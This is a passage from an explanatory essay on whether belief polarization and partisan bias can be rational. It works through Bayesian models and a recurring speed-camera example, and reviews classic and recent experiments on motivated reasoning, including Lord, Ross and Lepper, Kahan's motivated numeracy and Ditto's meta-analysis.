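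This explanation, unlike a general tendency to defend one's views, implies that unfamiliar kinds of evidence should not drive people apart. A 1993 experiment gives this a little support. It found polarization over capital punishment but not over affirmative action, and the experimenters guessed that participants knew the arguments about affirmative action less well. Benoît and Dubra caution that nobody designed these experiments to test their theory. The theory still leads them to advise that when people read the same evidence in opposite ways, settling the second question often helps more than supplying further evidence on the first. Another favourable report would only drive Dan further from Carla, whereas proof that the evaluators are honest would bring them together.

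### Whether enough evidence brings agreement

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two people see the same endless stream of evidence, and neither rules out anything the other considers possible, their predictions about what comes next will eventually merge. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture on the theorem, simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One begins by expecting heads on 11% of flips and the other on 89%, but after 600 flips their predictions differ by about one percentage point.

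Carla and Dan will also come to agree if they wait long enough. Suppose that the evaluators, whose honesty never changes, either publish a favourable report or don't, month after month, with the chances given above:

| Months | Favourable reports | Carla's confidence | Dan's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 74% | 39% |
| 2 | 2 | 84% | 28% |
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 29% |
| 100 | 80 | over 99% | 90% |

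Carla and Dan are much further apart after ten months than after one. But if the cameras were useless and evaluators were hiding it, about 90 of the 100 months would have brought a favourable report. Only 80 did, so Dan gives up his suspicion. Carla could also have changed her mind. If every month had brought a favourable report, her confidence in the cameras would have dropped below 50% after the nineteenth month.

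Dan changes his mind because he is certain that a cover-up would produce favourable reports in exactly 90% of months. Suppose instead that he and Carla both allow a 5% chance that people hiding a failure would be more careful and publish favourable reports in only 80% of months. A long record of favourable reports in 80% of months would then be equally likely whether the cameras work and the evaluators are honest or the cameras are useless and the evaluators are careful liars. Carla still ends up more than 99% confident that the cameras work, but Dan's confidence stays at 69% however many more months pass. They agree that there is an 80% chance of a favourable report next month, as Blackwell and Dubins' theorem requires, but they still disagree about whether the cameras work.

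In Carla and Dan's case, a smaller doubt would leave a smaller gap. But Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) prove in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that, for any standard model in which people come to agree, arbitrarily small doubts about what the signals mean can leave a substantial, permanent gap. Each person is then almost certain that he will learn the truth himself and that the other person won't.

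Whether this happens depends on how much probability people give to results far from what they expect. Disagreement can last if that probability falls off slowly, but not if it falls off as fast as under a normal, bell-shaped curve. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that when the doubts are tiny, the two people's beliefs come close and stay close for a long time before moving apart again. For most public disputes, that long period probably matters more than where the beliefs finally end up. Dan's example is more worrying, because a 5% doubt about how liars behave is ordinary.

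### Expecting to become more certain

Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, thinks these models leave out the most familiar feature of polarization, which is that people can predict it. If Ana takes a job with a road-safety group, she can probably guess that a year later she will be more confident that cameras work. Standard Bayesian reasoning does not allow her to expect this. Before the first report, Dan saw a 68% chance that he would end up at 39% and a 32% chance that he would end up at 73%, which averages out to the 50% he already held. An outsider who knew that a favourable report was coming could predict that Dan's confidence would fall, but if Dan had known this, his confidence would already have fallen.

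Two reasonable people can know that a piece of evidence will move them apart without knowing which way each will move. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart imagine two people who put the chance of some event at 10% and 90%. Both think there is a 50% chance that a fair coin toss will "match" the event, meaning that the coin lands heads and the event happens, or it lands tails and the event does not. Once they see the coin, one of them drops to 10% and the other rises to 90%, and who rises depends on how it lands.

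Dorst (2023) argues in *Rational Polarization* that, contrary to the standard assumptions, it can be rational to expect your opinion to move in a particular direction. His reason is that some evidence is ambiguous, meaning that even a rational person should be unsure how confident it ought to make her. Searching for something often produces ambiguous evidence only when the search fails. Someone who looks for an English word that fits the pattern F _ _ E S T and thinks of "forest" knows that there is one. Someone who finds nothing has some reason to think there isn't one, but it is hard to say how much, because she may just be bad at such puzzles.

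The same applies when Ana looks for flaws in an unwelcome study. She knows what to make of a flaw if she finds one, but if she doesn't, she has to judge how much that counts in the study's favour, and she may reasonably give it less weight than an ideal calculation would. In Dorst's account, each search makes her beliefs more accurate on average, but the gain is larger when there is a flaw to find. If she keeps looking for flaws only in the evidence for one side, she should expect her beliefs to drift towards the other. Dorst reports an experiment that supports the effect, and simulations in which it produces both confirmation bias and the tendency of like-minded groups to become more extreme as they talk.

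*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, defends the rule Dorst gives up, treating it as Bayesian orthodoxy. The usual argument for the rule is that if Ana already expects next year's evidence to make her surer, on average, she should either be surer now or suspect that she will weigh the evidence badly. This seems right when she can see the problem and correct for it. Dorst's case is stronger for someone who can't tell how much weight a failed search deserves, and so can't calculate the correction.

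### Do people actually polarize for these reasons?

A model can show that polarization could be reasonable without showing that anyone's polarization is. Jern and colleagues accept this about their reanalysis of the well-known capital punishment experiment. They offer two sets of assumptions that would have made the participants' divergence rational, but they don't claim that the participants held either. In an earlier essay in Phenomenal World, Dorst likewise conceded that he could not establish that people are rational in the way they actually reason, only that they could be. Dan's conclusion depends on his 90% chance of a cover-up, and a critic can always say that he made up the figure to protect what he already thought. Tappin and Gadsby raised this concern about Bayesian models in general.

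Answering the critic requires showing that people held the second belief before they saw the evidence. Plous asked his participants whether it mattered more that the safeguards had worked or that the breakdown had happened, and their answers matched the direction in which their views had shifted. But he was asking about an article they had just read, so biased readers could have picked whichever answer suited them.

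Jern and colleagues avoided this problem by giving people the second belief. They invented a patient who has one of four diseases, with L1 and L2 in one class and Y1 and Y2 in another. In a version they use to explain the idea, a doctor puts the chances at 5% for L1, 30% for L2, 40% for Y1 and 25% for Y2, so she is 65% sure the disease is in the Y class. One test then points to L1 and another to Y1. They can't both be right, and since L1 was unlikely to begin with, she should suspect the first test. If the tests are right 70% of the time, her confidence in the Y class rises to 82%. A colleague with the opposite starting figures becomes surer of the L class from the same two results.

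Jern and colleagues showed 417 people a chart of how common each disease was, followed by two conflicting test results. When they also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% of those who should have become more certain did so, compared with 22% of a control group whose results named only the class of disease. Without that question, those who should have become more certain most often became less certain. The researchers call this "qualified support" for their account, which seems fair, because people moved in the direction the model predicts more often than chance would explain, but a majority did not.

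In 2025, Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated the experiment with 314 Americans in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*. Again, more people became surer when they should have, 45% compared with 31% in the control group, but their average confidence barely rose more than the control group's. People moved apart less than ideal reasoners would have. Their answers best fitted a model of someone who keeps only about two possibilities in mind at once. These results count against treating polarization as a sign of bias, since some people in this task erred by polarizing too little. They also make it harder to assume that people in a heated dispute move apart because they have worked through the implications of their second beliefs.

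Gelpí and colleagues then added a financial motive. They gave 1,206 people invented local problems, such as an acidic lake, and told half of them that one possible cause would mean a 5% increase in their taxes. Those people found the problem more relevant to themselves, but the tax increase had no significant effect on how they revised their beliefs. This is weak evidence about someone like Ana, because a hypothetical tax increase is a much smaller stake than a campaign she once ran in her own town.

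## Why can a wish look exactly like a prior belief?

Dan's critic suspects he was quick to believe in a cover-up because he wanted the cameras to fail. The critic may never be able to tell whether this is true by watching how Dan responds to further reports. If wishes affect beliefs in a certain simple way, a person with a wish responds to every possible piece of evidence just as a person with a different prior and no wish would.

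### Adding a wish to Bayes' rule

Little (2019), in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, treats forming a belief as a compromise between the accuracy and directional motives that Kunda distinguished. A person considers the possible conclusions and settles on the one with the highest total of:

log(posterior probability of the conclusion) + v(conclusion)

The first term represents the accuracy motive and is larger for conclusions that the evidence makes more probable. The second, v, is how much she likes holding the conclusion, whatever the evidence. If she likes all the conclusions equally, she picks the most probable one. Little offers this sum as a first approximation to any process in which both motives operate, and doesn't assume that anyone calculates it in their head.

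By Bayes' rule, the log of the posterior is the log of the prior plus the log of the probability of the evidence if the conclusion is true, minus a term that is the same for every conclusion and so can't affect the choice. That leaves:

log(prior) + v + log(probability of the evidence if the conclusion is true)

The first two terms add up to log(prior × e^v), so she chooses the same conclusion as someone with no wish whose prior was proportional to her prior times e^v. This is true for any evidence, because v doesn't depend on it. In *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, Little calls that person her "Fully Bayesian Equivalent".

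In this version she picks a single conclusion, but *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs* (Little, 2022) also gives one in which she keeps a probability for each possibility. She multiplies each Bayesian probability by e^v, then rescales them all to add up to one. For a claim that is either true or false, this multiplies the odds by a fixed number, as a prior or a likelihood ratio also does.

### Carla's wish and Ana's prior

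Suppose that Carla reads the county's study instead of her city's reports. The evidence she has seen so far supports 50%, but a speeding driver once injured her brother, and she badly wants cameras to work. Her wish multiplies her odds by 9, so before reading the study she says she is 90% sure, as Ana does. The study's likelihood ratio is 0.15/0.85, and Carla arrives at:

1/1 × 0.15/0.85 × 9 = 1.59, which is a probability of 61%.

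Ana also ended at 61%, because she multiplied the same three numbers. The match continues as more studies come out:

| Unfavourable studies | Ana, with a 90% prior and no wish | Carla, with her wish | What Carla's evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 1 | 61% | 61% | 15% |
| 2 | 22% | 22% | 3% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 0.5% |

If Ana's 90% came from a dozen sound studies, 61% is the right figure for her. Carla should be at 15%, but she gives the same answers as Ana at every step and gives up her belief just as readily. This is **observational equivalence**, where two explanations predict the same behaviour, so we can't tell them apart by observing it.

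Ben can't tell Carla from Ana by asking how much she trusts the study, even though Carla has no particular feelings about the county's researchers. Someone who was 50% sure that cameras work would still trust the study at 70% after seeing the result. Carla's trust falls to 32%, as Ana's did, because if cameras work, the study must have been unreliable. In a similar example from Little, a newspaper accuses a politician of using her position to enrich herself, and one of her supporters may decide that the newspaper is biased. He has no wish about the newspaper itself, but he needs this belief to keep a good opinion of her that fits the facts.

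The equivalence also holds when the question is how much cameras help. Suppose Carla's evidence suggests that they cut crashes by 10%, and her uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Her v rises by 0.1 for every extra point. In Little's model, a wish shifts the conclusion by the slope of v times the variance, or 0.1 × 100 = 10 points, so she says 20%. Next, an equally uncertain study finds no reduction. Her evidence now supports 5%, with a variance of 50, so the wish adds 5 points and she says 10%. Someone with no wish who started at 20% with the same uncertainty would average 20% and 0% and also say 10%. As evidence builds up, the variance shrinks and the wish matters less, as a prior does.

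### Neither convicted nor cleared

Even if Ben wrote down every figure Ana and Carla ever gave him, he couldn't tell which of them had the wish. Little concludes that comparing how people with different priors or party loyalties respond to information has "no diagnostic value in detecting motivated reasoning". This remains true when people revise several beliefs together or revise them repeatedly over time.

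Motivated reasoning is just as hard to rule out as to prove. For any wish of this kind, some prior would make all of Carla's answers reasonable, so finding one doesn't clear her. The same limit applies to Jern and colleagues' reconstruction of the capital punishment experiment.

To check whether the 90% rests on good evidence, Ben would have to ask where it came from and look at that evidence. Ana can name her dozen studies, and Carla can't. The psychologist Keith Stanovich also appeals to the origin of priors when he defends experiments on political bias. He grants that differing priors may explain what happens during the experiments, but suggests that people's wishes produced those priors. Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, replies that Stanovich may be right, but that the experiments can't show it because they provide no evidence about where participants'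 beliefs came from.

### A wish that changes how people read the evidence

Little's result depends on the wish attaching to the conclusion. Other researchers think it acts earlier, when people interpret evidence. According to the legal scholar Dan Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project, in politically motivated reasoning a person's ideological predisposition determines the likelihood ratio she gives to new evidence. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, likewise takes motivated reasoning to mean interpreting information in ways that favour what one would like to believe. On this view, a wish can affect a person's reasoning again each time she receives evidence.

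Suppose Ana's campaign leads her to give each unfavourable study a likelihood ratio of 0.5 when it should be 0.18. Three studies should take her from 90% to 5%. Instead she goes to 82%, then 69%, then 53%. This kind of wish leaves a trace that grows with every study, but Ben can recognise it only if he knows that 0.18 is correct. Somebody who thought, for good reasons, that such studies were reliable one time in three would also use 0.5. After a single study, somebody who underweights all evidence, as people did with the bags of chips, might also say 82%, and so would somebody who had used her prior twice.

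Little and Nunnari (2025) point out in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that to tell whether a person followed Bayes' rule, one needs to know the true probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, as well as her prior and posterior. With chips, the contents of the bags determine these probabilities. With a study of speed cameras, Ben knows them only because he and Ana agreed in advance that the study was 70% likely to be reliable. Without that agreement, he could show only that she reads the study differently than he does.

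### Distrust or denial over climate change

Most Democrats in the United States believe that human activity is a primary cause of climate change, and Republicans are much less likely to. Sceptics may want the truth but disagree with others about whom to trust. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that most of the findings fit this explanation as well as the popular one, that sceptics reject the science because it contradicts what they want to believe.

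In one experiment, Druckman and a colleague told participants that scientists agree humans are causing climate change. The message made Democrats and Republicans with little political knowledge surer of this. Knowledgeable Republicans didn't change their views. They may have been protecting their position, or they may already have had little confidence in climate scientists.

Another researcher showed Republicans eight messages calling for more government action on climate change. None increased their support, and three reduced it. The reductions look like stronger evidence of a motive, because an unconvincing argument should leave a listener's view unchanged. But Druckman and McGrath note that a listener may think a speaker is knowledgeable, has interests opposed to hers, and is addressing somebody else. She can then reasonably take his advice as a reason to do the opposite, much as Dan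 took the city's favourable report as a bad sign. This explanation fits messages from a Democrat better than messages from a Republican, and the experiment used both.

Druckman and McGrath conclude that there is little clear evidence on whether motivated reasoning about climate change is common or rare. The answer matters for persuading sceptics. If they distrust scientists, evidence from a source they do trust may change their minds. If they are defending a conclusion, better evidence may do little, and it may work better to change what they are trying to achieve, or to show that accepting the evidence does not threaten their values.

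The problem is, if anything, worse than they describe. They count someone as accuracy-motivated only if that person's prior on the question doesn't affect how credible they find the evidence. Ana fails this test because her prior lowered her trust in the study, as Bayes' rule required. So even if a researcher could show that people's beliefs about climate change affected their view of a scientific report, this would not establish a directional motive.

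### Williams's case for partisan motives

Williams accepts that purely cognitive explanations can fit the experiments, but he argues that fitting the data is a low standard. Scientists, he says, also prefer theories that are simple, agree with what is known elsewhere and explain many findings at once. His own theory is that a party's supporters unconsciously behave like its press secretaries, looking for whatever helps justify its claim to power.

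Because a press secretary who denied obvious facts would persuade nobody, Williams expects partisans to accept facts they cannot avoid and then interpret them in their party's favour. During the Iraq war, Democratic and Republican voters in one sample came to agree on the number of American casualties and on the failure to find weapons of mass destruction, but they still disagreed about whether the number was high and why the weapons had not been found. Williams adds that people who only wanted the truth would be wary of obviously slanted news, yet partisans seek it out. Sports fans and people caught up in ethnic or international conflicts favour their own side in similar ways, and he thinks it would be an odd coincidence if wishes shaped beliefs there but not in politics.

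This is a good argument that wishes influence political beliefs in general, though some of the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. In one experiment, liberals and conservatives judged the same behaviour by protesters differently depending on whether they were told the protest was against abortion or for gay rights. Williams first concedes that prior beliefs about the protesters might explain this, but later counts it among the findings that favour his theory. The theory is also hard to refute, because it expects partisans both to resist evidence and to yield to it. Williams does admit that it fits awkwardly with the finding that partisans sometimes avoid hearing the other side's views, which a press secretary would want to know.

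Even if Williams is right about partisans as a group, we can't tell from his argument which of them are affected on a particular question. It would give Ben some reason to suspect Ana before hearing her case, and the same reason to suspect himself.

### Believing as an unconscious decision

Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, proposes a different model, in which people unconsciously choose what to believe. They first work out the posterior probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule. They then combine these probabilities with the value of accepting each hypothesis if it is true and if it is false, and the one with the highest expected value becomes their conscious belief. In his example, accepting that climate change is real is worth 10 if it is and 2 if it isn't. If a person unconsciously estimates a 20% chance that it is real, the expected value of accepting it is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2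 = 3.6. If accepting that it is a hoax is worth only 2, she will consciously believe in climate change. Blaise Pascal argued that people should decide whether to believe in God by a similar calculation. Rigoli suggests that people already form ordinary beliefs this way.

In MacCoun's argument about voting, how bad a mistake would be can affect what Ana does about cameras, but not how strongly she thinks the evidence counts. In Rigoli's model it affects the belief as well. He cites a 2009 experiment in which people read about a child who picks and eats apples in an orchard where some apples are deadly. They gave a higher probability that the child would pick a poisonous one if the father might put up a fence after hearing their estimate than if he could do nothing. That is some evidence for the model, but the participants may have reported a higher figure than they believed, to be on the safe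 side.

Rigoli rejects representing a wish as a biased prior. He argues that people would then overestimate the chance of whatever they hope is true, and that the evidence for such optimism is mixed. This objection has less force against Little, because v measures how much someone likes holding a conclusion, and a cautious person may prefer to believe that the apples are dangerous.

The equivalence also holds in Rigoli's model, at least when there are two hypotheses. Suppose that wrongly dismissing a danger would be four times as bad for someone as wrongly fearing it. She will accept that the danger is real whenever her estimate is above 20%. Given the same evidence, a person with nothing at stake who believes whatever he thinks more likely than not will reach the same conclusion if his prior odds of danger are four times hers. The two might still differ in how confident they feel, because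 Rigoli calculates confidence from the gap between the expected values.

### What would break the equivalence

Carla matches Ana only as long as her wish stays the same, so an experimenter can tell them apart by changing the wish and leaving the evidence alone. If a coin toss decided that Carla had to argue against cameras, and her confidence in them then fell, a prior couldn't explain the change, because the coin toss is not evidence about crashes.

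Some tests detect only a wish that changes how people read evidence. One such test gives people a report from a source they know is right 70% of the time, so everyone can calculate the likelihood ratio. Carla would pass because she reads the report correctly, and her wish has already influenced her starting estimate of 90%.

Little and Nunnari propose another test, based on the principle Kelly used against dogmatism, that the order of the evidence should make no difference. They tell some people which side they will have to argue for and then show them the evidence, and do the reverse for others. If the people told first end up further towards their assigned side, knowing it probably affected how they took in the evidence. But Carla's wish multiplies her odds by 9 whenever she acquires it, so she would end up with the same belief in either order. People may therefore still be believing what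 they want to believe even if the test finds no effect of order.

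## What did the classic experiments on biased judgement find?

Most of the famous experiments on biased judgement compare how people with opposite opinions react to the same evidence. Little's result makes these comparisons hard to interpret, because different priors can produce the same reactions as a desire to reach a particular conclusion. But different priors explain some of the findings much better than others.

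### Two studies of the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, tested whether mixed evidence brings opponents closer together or drives them further apart. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong and consistent views on capital punishment, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. One of the studies used murder rates over time, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so a preference for one method couldn't explain the students' reactions.

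For each study, the students first read a card giving only the result and reported how far it had changed their views. They then read about the method, critics' objections and the replies to them. After that they rated the study, explained their ratings in an essay, and again reported how far their views had changed. All the scales ran from −8 to 8.

| Average answer | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
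|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Reported change in support after both studies | +1.5 | −1.7 |

Both sides gave the better mark to the study they agreed with, and both said that reading the two studies had strengthened their view.

A difference in priors can account for the marks, just as Ana's prior made her trust a favourable study far more than an equally good unfavourable one. The two sides' moving apart is harder to explain, because two equally good studies with opposite results should leave each reader's view unchanged. For the movement to be reasonable, the students would have needed a second belief of the kind that separated Carla and Dan.

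The case for bias therefore depends mostly on the polarization, which the researchers measured poorly. They asked students how much their views had changed instead of comparing their opinions before and after. A student who has just written an essay defending her marks may say she is now more in favour when she only means that she is still in favour. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarization on capital punishment when they used reported change, and it was generally stronger among people with extreme views. According to Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, no replication that compared answers before and after has found polarization. This may be partly because someone who starts at the top of the scale cannot move any higher. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that some people moved from a moderate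 position to a more extreme one, but infrequently.

After reading only the result cards, however, supporters who learned that a study had found no deterrence said they had become less supportive, by 0.7 points, and opponents who learned that a study had found deterrence said they had become less opposed, by 0.4. Both groups moved back toward their original views after reading the details and criticisms. They seem to have briefly accepted the unwelcome result and then found reasons to set it aside, much like the people Kelly describes who look harder for flaws in evidence against their views.

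Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment online with 118 people and got very similar results. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points towards the death penalty, and opponents 3.1 points away from it. Guess and Coppock object that everyone in the original experiment read the same mixture of evidence, so there was no comparison group. Thinking and writing about capital punishment might make people report stronger views whatever they read.

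Guess and Coppock randomly assigned 686 people to read different combinations of studies. According to the corrected figures in *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*, replacing two studies that found evidence against deterrence with two that found evidence for it would raise support for the death penalty by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale among supporters and by 0.23 points among opponents. Neither of the estimates behind the opponents' figure was statistically significant, so opponents may not have moved at all. On average, neither side moved against the evidence, although the 1979 experiment had suggested people would.

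### Arguments about guns and affirmative action

In 2006 the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge published experiments in which people read arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. *How People Reason About Stare Decisis*, a paper on attitudes to legal precedent, lists the biases they described. People preferred to look for information that agreed with them, rated arguments on their own side as stronger, spent longer on arguments they disagreed with, and held more extreme views after reading a balanced set of arguments. They did this even when encouraged to be objective, so they were probably not just deliberately arguing for their own side.

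Most of this could happen without any wish to reach a particular conclusion. Someone may consult organisations on her own side because she has found them more reliable. If she looks for flaws mainly in the opposing arguments, she will end up surer of her view, as Ana did when she checked only the unfavourable studies. But the participants do not seem to have allowed for how one-sided their search was.

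The size of the bias is also hard to judge because the arguments on the two sides were different. If the arguments for gun control were better, a supporter who rated them higher was partly right. Psychologists who later combined the results of many such experiments left out Taber and Lodge's for this reason.

### A table of numbers about skin cream or guns

Dan Kahan and three colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking a question that had a correct answer. They gave people a table of study results and asked what it showed. Some people got a table about whether a skin cream helped with a rash, and others got one about whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime.

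The tables were easy to misread. Suppose 300 people use a cream and 225 of them get better, while 100 people don't use it and 85 of them get better. The recovery rate is higher without the cream (85%) than with it (75%), but at first glance the cream seems to work because 225 is much more than 85.

As expected, people who are good with numbers did better on the skin cream question. On the gun control question, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. When it didn't, they were more likely than less numerate people to dismiss the data as flawed, according to a summary by Kahan quoted in the blog post *Kahan and the Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*. Researchers call this effect **motivated numeracy**. Kahan concluded that politically motivated reasoning comes from too much rationality, because people use their skill to protect their standing in a group.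 The post objects that reasoning well only when it helps one's cause is still a failure to reason well, which seems right.

A prior should not change how someone reads a table of numbers, so people who misread the table made a mistake. But they could make it without wanting a particular answer, if they have a prior and check only results that surprise them. Suppose everyone first gets the tempting wrong answer. If that answer is that gun bans work, people who already think so will stop there. People who doubt it will look again, and those who are good with numbers will find the right answer. Numerate people will then split along political lines, while less numerate people will mostly get it wrong whatever they believe. Few people have expectations about a new skin cream, so there is no such split there.

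By 2020, other researchers had reported similar effects of skill in three more studies that made the same kind of comparison, though a 2018 study by Lind and colleagues was an exception. A preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues in 2021 did not find that numeracy made political bias worse.

### Outcome switching and party cues

In **outcome switching**, researchers describe the same method to everyone but vary whether the result suits the person's views. Kahan's tables work this way. In an earlier experiment, he told some people that those who accept climate change score higher on a test of open-minded thinking, and others that sceptics do. People on the political left tended to think the test more valid when told that believers scored higher, and people on the right when told that sceptics did.

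The **party cues** design keeps a policy's content the same and changes who endorses it. In *Party Over Policy*, Cohen (2003) gave Democrats and Republicans the same welfare policies and said that either most Democrats or most Republicans in Congress strongly supported them. Participants from both parties thought better of a policy when their own party supported it.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that these experiments often vary more than whether the information suits someone's politics. To show that a motive affects reasoning, an experimenter must make a change that affects people's answers only through that motive. Reversing a study's result also changes whether it agrees with what people already believe, and that alone was enough to raise or lower Ana's trust in the county's study.

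An endorsement can also be evidence about a policy. Suppose a Democrat has found that eight in ten policies supported by most congressional Democrats suit her values, but only three in ten supported by most congressional Republicans do. If she reads an unfamiliar welfare plan and isn't sure how it would work, she can reasonably think better of it when she hears that Democrats support it. The party's support is weaker evidence about a policy she understands well.

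Given this criticism, the size of the difference between the two groups doesn't measure how much wishes affected them. Wishes may still have had an effect, since Cohen's Democrats may have both trusted their party and wanted it to be right.

### The size of partisan bias

Psychologists define **partisan bias** as judging the same information more favourably when it suits one's own political side. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 American experiments with 18,815 participants to estimate how large this bias is and whether liberals or conservatives show more of it. It included only experiments in which the information was nearly identical for both sides and people judged the information itself. It left out experiments that measured only people's opinions afterwards, because prior beliefs can reasonably affect those.

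The average correlation between how congenial the information was and how well people rated it was 0.245, where 0 would mean no bias. This is equivalent to a gap of roughly half a standard deviation between ratings of congenial and uncongenial information. If one person rated information that suited her side and another rated information that didn't, the first person's rating would be higher about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference small enough to be chance. The average was nearly the same whether experiments varied the content or the source.

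The effect varied widely between experiments, and Ditto and colleagues estimate that the true effect in most studies of this kind lies between almost zero and about 0.49. The average was 0.27 in published studies and 0.14 in unpublished ones, though other checks did not suggest that unpublished results had been missed. The two classic experiments gave the largest effects, 0.70 for Cohen with 79 people and 0.64 for Lord and colleagues with 48, so on their own they make people look more biased than they usually are in these experiments. An experiment on health care with 1,633 people gave 0.29.

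Kahan's gun control tables gave an overall effect of 0.21 in this analysis. The effect was 0.35 among conservatives but only 0.07 among liberals, which was not statistically significant. The two sides were nearly equally biased on average across many topics, but on some topics one side showed much more bias than the other.

### Is partisan bias irrational?

In *False Equivalence* (2019), a reply to the analysis, Jonathan Baron and John Jost argued that researchers had chosen topics in ways that made the two sides look equally biased. They also argued that the experiments did not measure bias at all, since it is "perfectly rational to evaluate new information on the basis of prior beliefs".

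Ditto and colleagues (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, answer that few of the experiments set out to compare liberals with conservatives, so the researchers had little reason to design them to show equal bias in both groups. On rationality, they point out that Bayes' rule explains how to combine a prior with a likelihood ratio but not how to choose the ratio. Someone who judged new information only by whether it fitted her beliefs would reject even excellent evidence against them and could never discover that she was wrong.

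Ditto and colleagues are right that a prior should not determine the likelihood ratio, but the ratings do not show that it did. Ana and Ben gave the county's study the same likelihood ratio, and their trust in it differed only after they saw the result. An experimenter who asked them to rate the study at that point would find the gap that Ditto and colleagues call bias. To find out whether Ana had made a mistake, the experimenter would need to know how far she had changed her mind about cameras, which is the kind of measure Ditto and colleagues left out.

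Ditto and colleagues also give examples in which prior beliefs seem to be a poor justification for the difference in judgement. People judged the same dirty campaign trick as more wrong when the other party used it, and the same behaviour at a protest as closer to intimidation when they opposed the cause. In another experiment, people were more willing to accept an unclear ballot mark as valid if the vote was for their own candidate.

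The ballot is the best example, because a general belief that one's own side is more honest doesn't help anyone judge whether a mark is valid. But in the researchers' own analysis, the effect in that experiment was only 0.04 among 100 people and was not statistically significant. The effect for the protest was much larger, at 0.37, but people's prior beliefs about the protesters might explain it, as Williams concedes. The effect for the campaign trick was 0.19, and it is hard to see how believing that one party cheats more could make the same trick worse.

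They also asked 401 Americans whether results like these showed bias. More than 90% said yes for each type of result, including 98% for ratings of a study's methods. This is good evidence of what people mean when they accuse each other of bias, but weaker evidence that the accusation is correct, since most of the same people would probably call Ana biased for trusting the county's study less after reading its result.

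A person's rating of a study can also be a poor guide to whether it changed her mind. In 1987 Kunda had people read research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee criticised the research more than men and other women did, but they also became considerably more worried about getting the disease.

### Are people who reason better more biased?

Americans who are better educated or score higher on tests of reasoning tend to disagree more along party lines about climate change and several other factual questions. Kahan thinks this is because they are better at defending what their side believes.

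Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, tested for bias by working out how far people's beliefs should move. They gave 501 Americans 16 political statements, such as that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under President Trump. Half the statements favoured each party if true, and half were true. Participants rated how likely each statement was to be true, saw a "TRUE" or "FALSE" label that they knew was right two times in three, and later rated it again. The likelihood ratio of "TRUE" is therefore 2, so someone who starts at 60% should move to 75%.

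People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the correct figure, though this was clear only when the researchers measured the gap in percentage points. Compared with Bayes' rule, high scorers moved about the right amount both on signals that favoured their party and on those that didn't, while low scorers moved too little on the welcome signals and too far on the unwelcome ones. High scorers therefore moved more than low scorers on welcome signals and less on unwelcome ones, which could be mistaken for bias. In a second study, where the researchers asked people how informative they thought the signals were, high scorers again came closer to Bayes' rule.

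Carla would still pass this test, because it takes people's starting beliefs as given. It also doesn't test Kahan's idea that clever people are better at finding fault with evidence, because a word that is right two times in three gives them nothing to argue with.

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, asked Americans how far they agreed with six short, real arguments about climate change, three saying that humans are responsible for it and three saying that they are not. Half of the participants could take as long as they liked. The others had 28 seconds for each argument and had to remember a pattern of dots while they answered, which made it difficult to think carefully. If people use reasoning to protect their party's position, time to think should widen the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

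In two studies, party had some effect on people's judgements of arguments about climate change, but time to think did not increase it once the researchers had accounted for what people already believed about climate change. Thinking made people's judgements fit those beliefs more closely, whichever party they supported. When people had time to think about arguments against human-caused climate change, those who accepted it agreed about 8 points less, while those who denied it agreed 13 points more in one study and 10 points more in the other. Thinking made no significant difference to how people judged arguments in favour.

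This is good evidence against the idea that people reason to protect their party, but it is less informative about whether they reason to protect their beliefs. Bago and colleagues admit that their results would look the same if people were rationalising what they already thought. They favour the view that people are trying to be accurate, partly because thinking strengthened the influence of existing beliefs most when the arguments were unfamiliar. They would expect people to defend their beliefs hardest when the arguments were familiar. But someone who has often defended her view probably has ready answers to the usual arguments, and wouldn't need extra time to produce them.

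The climate change deniers in Bago and colleagues' studies moved further from the scientific consensus when they had time to think, so the results do not mean that careful thought leads to the truth. If the deniers' reasoning was sound, the mistake lay in their prior beliefs. Bago and colleagues suggest that giving people accurate information over a long period may do more good than telling them to think harder.

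### Setting aside the question of rationality

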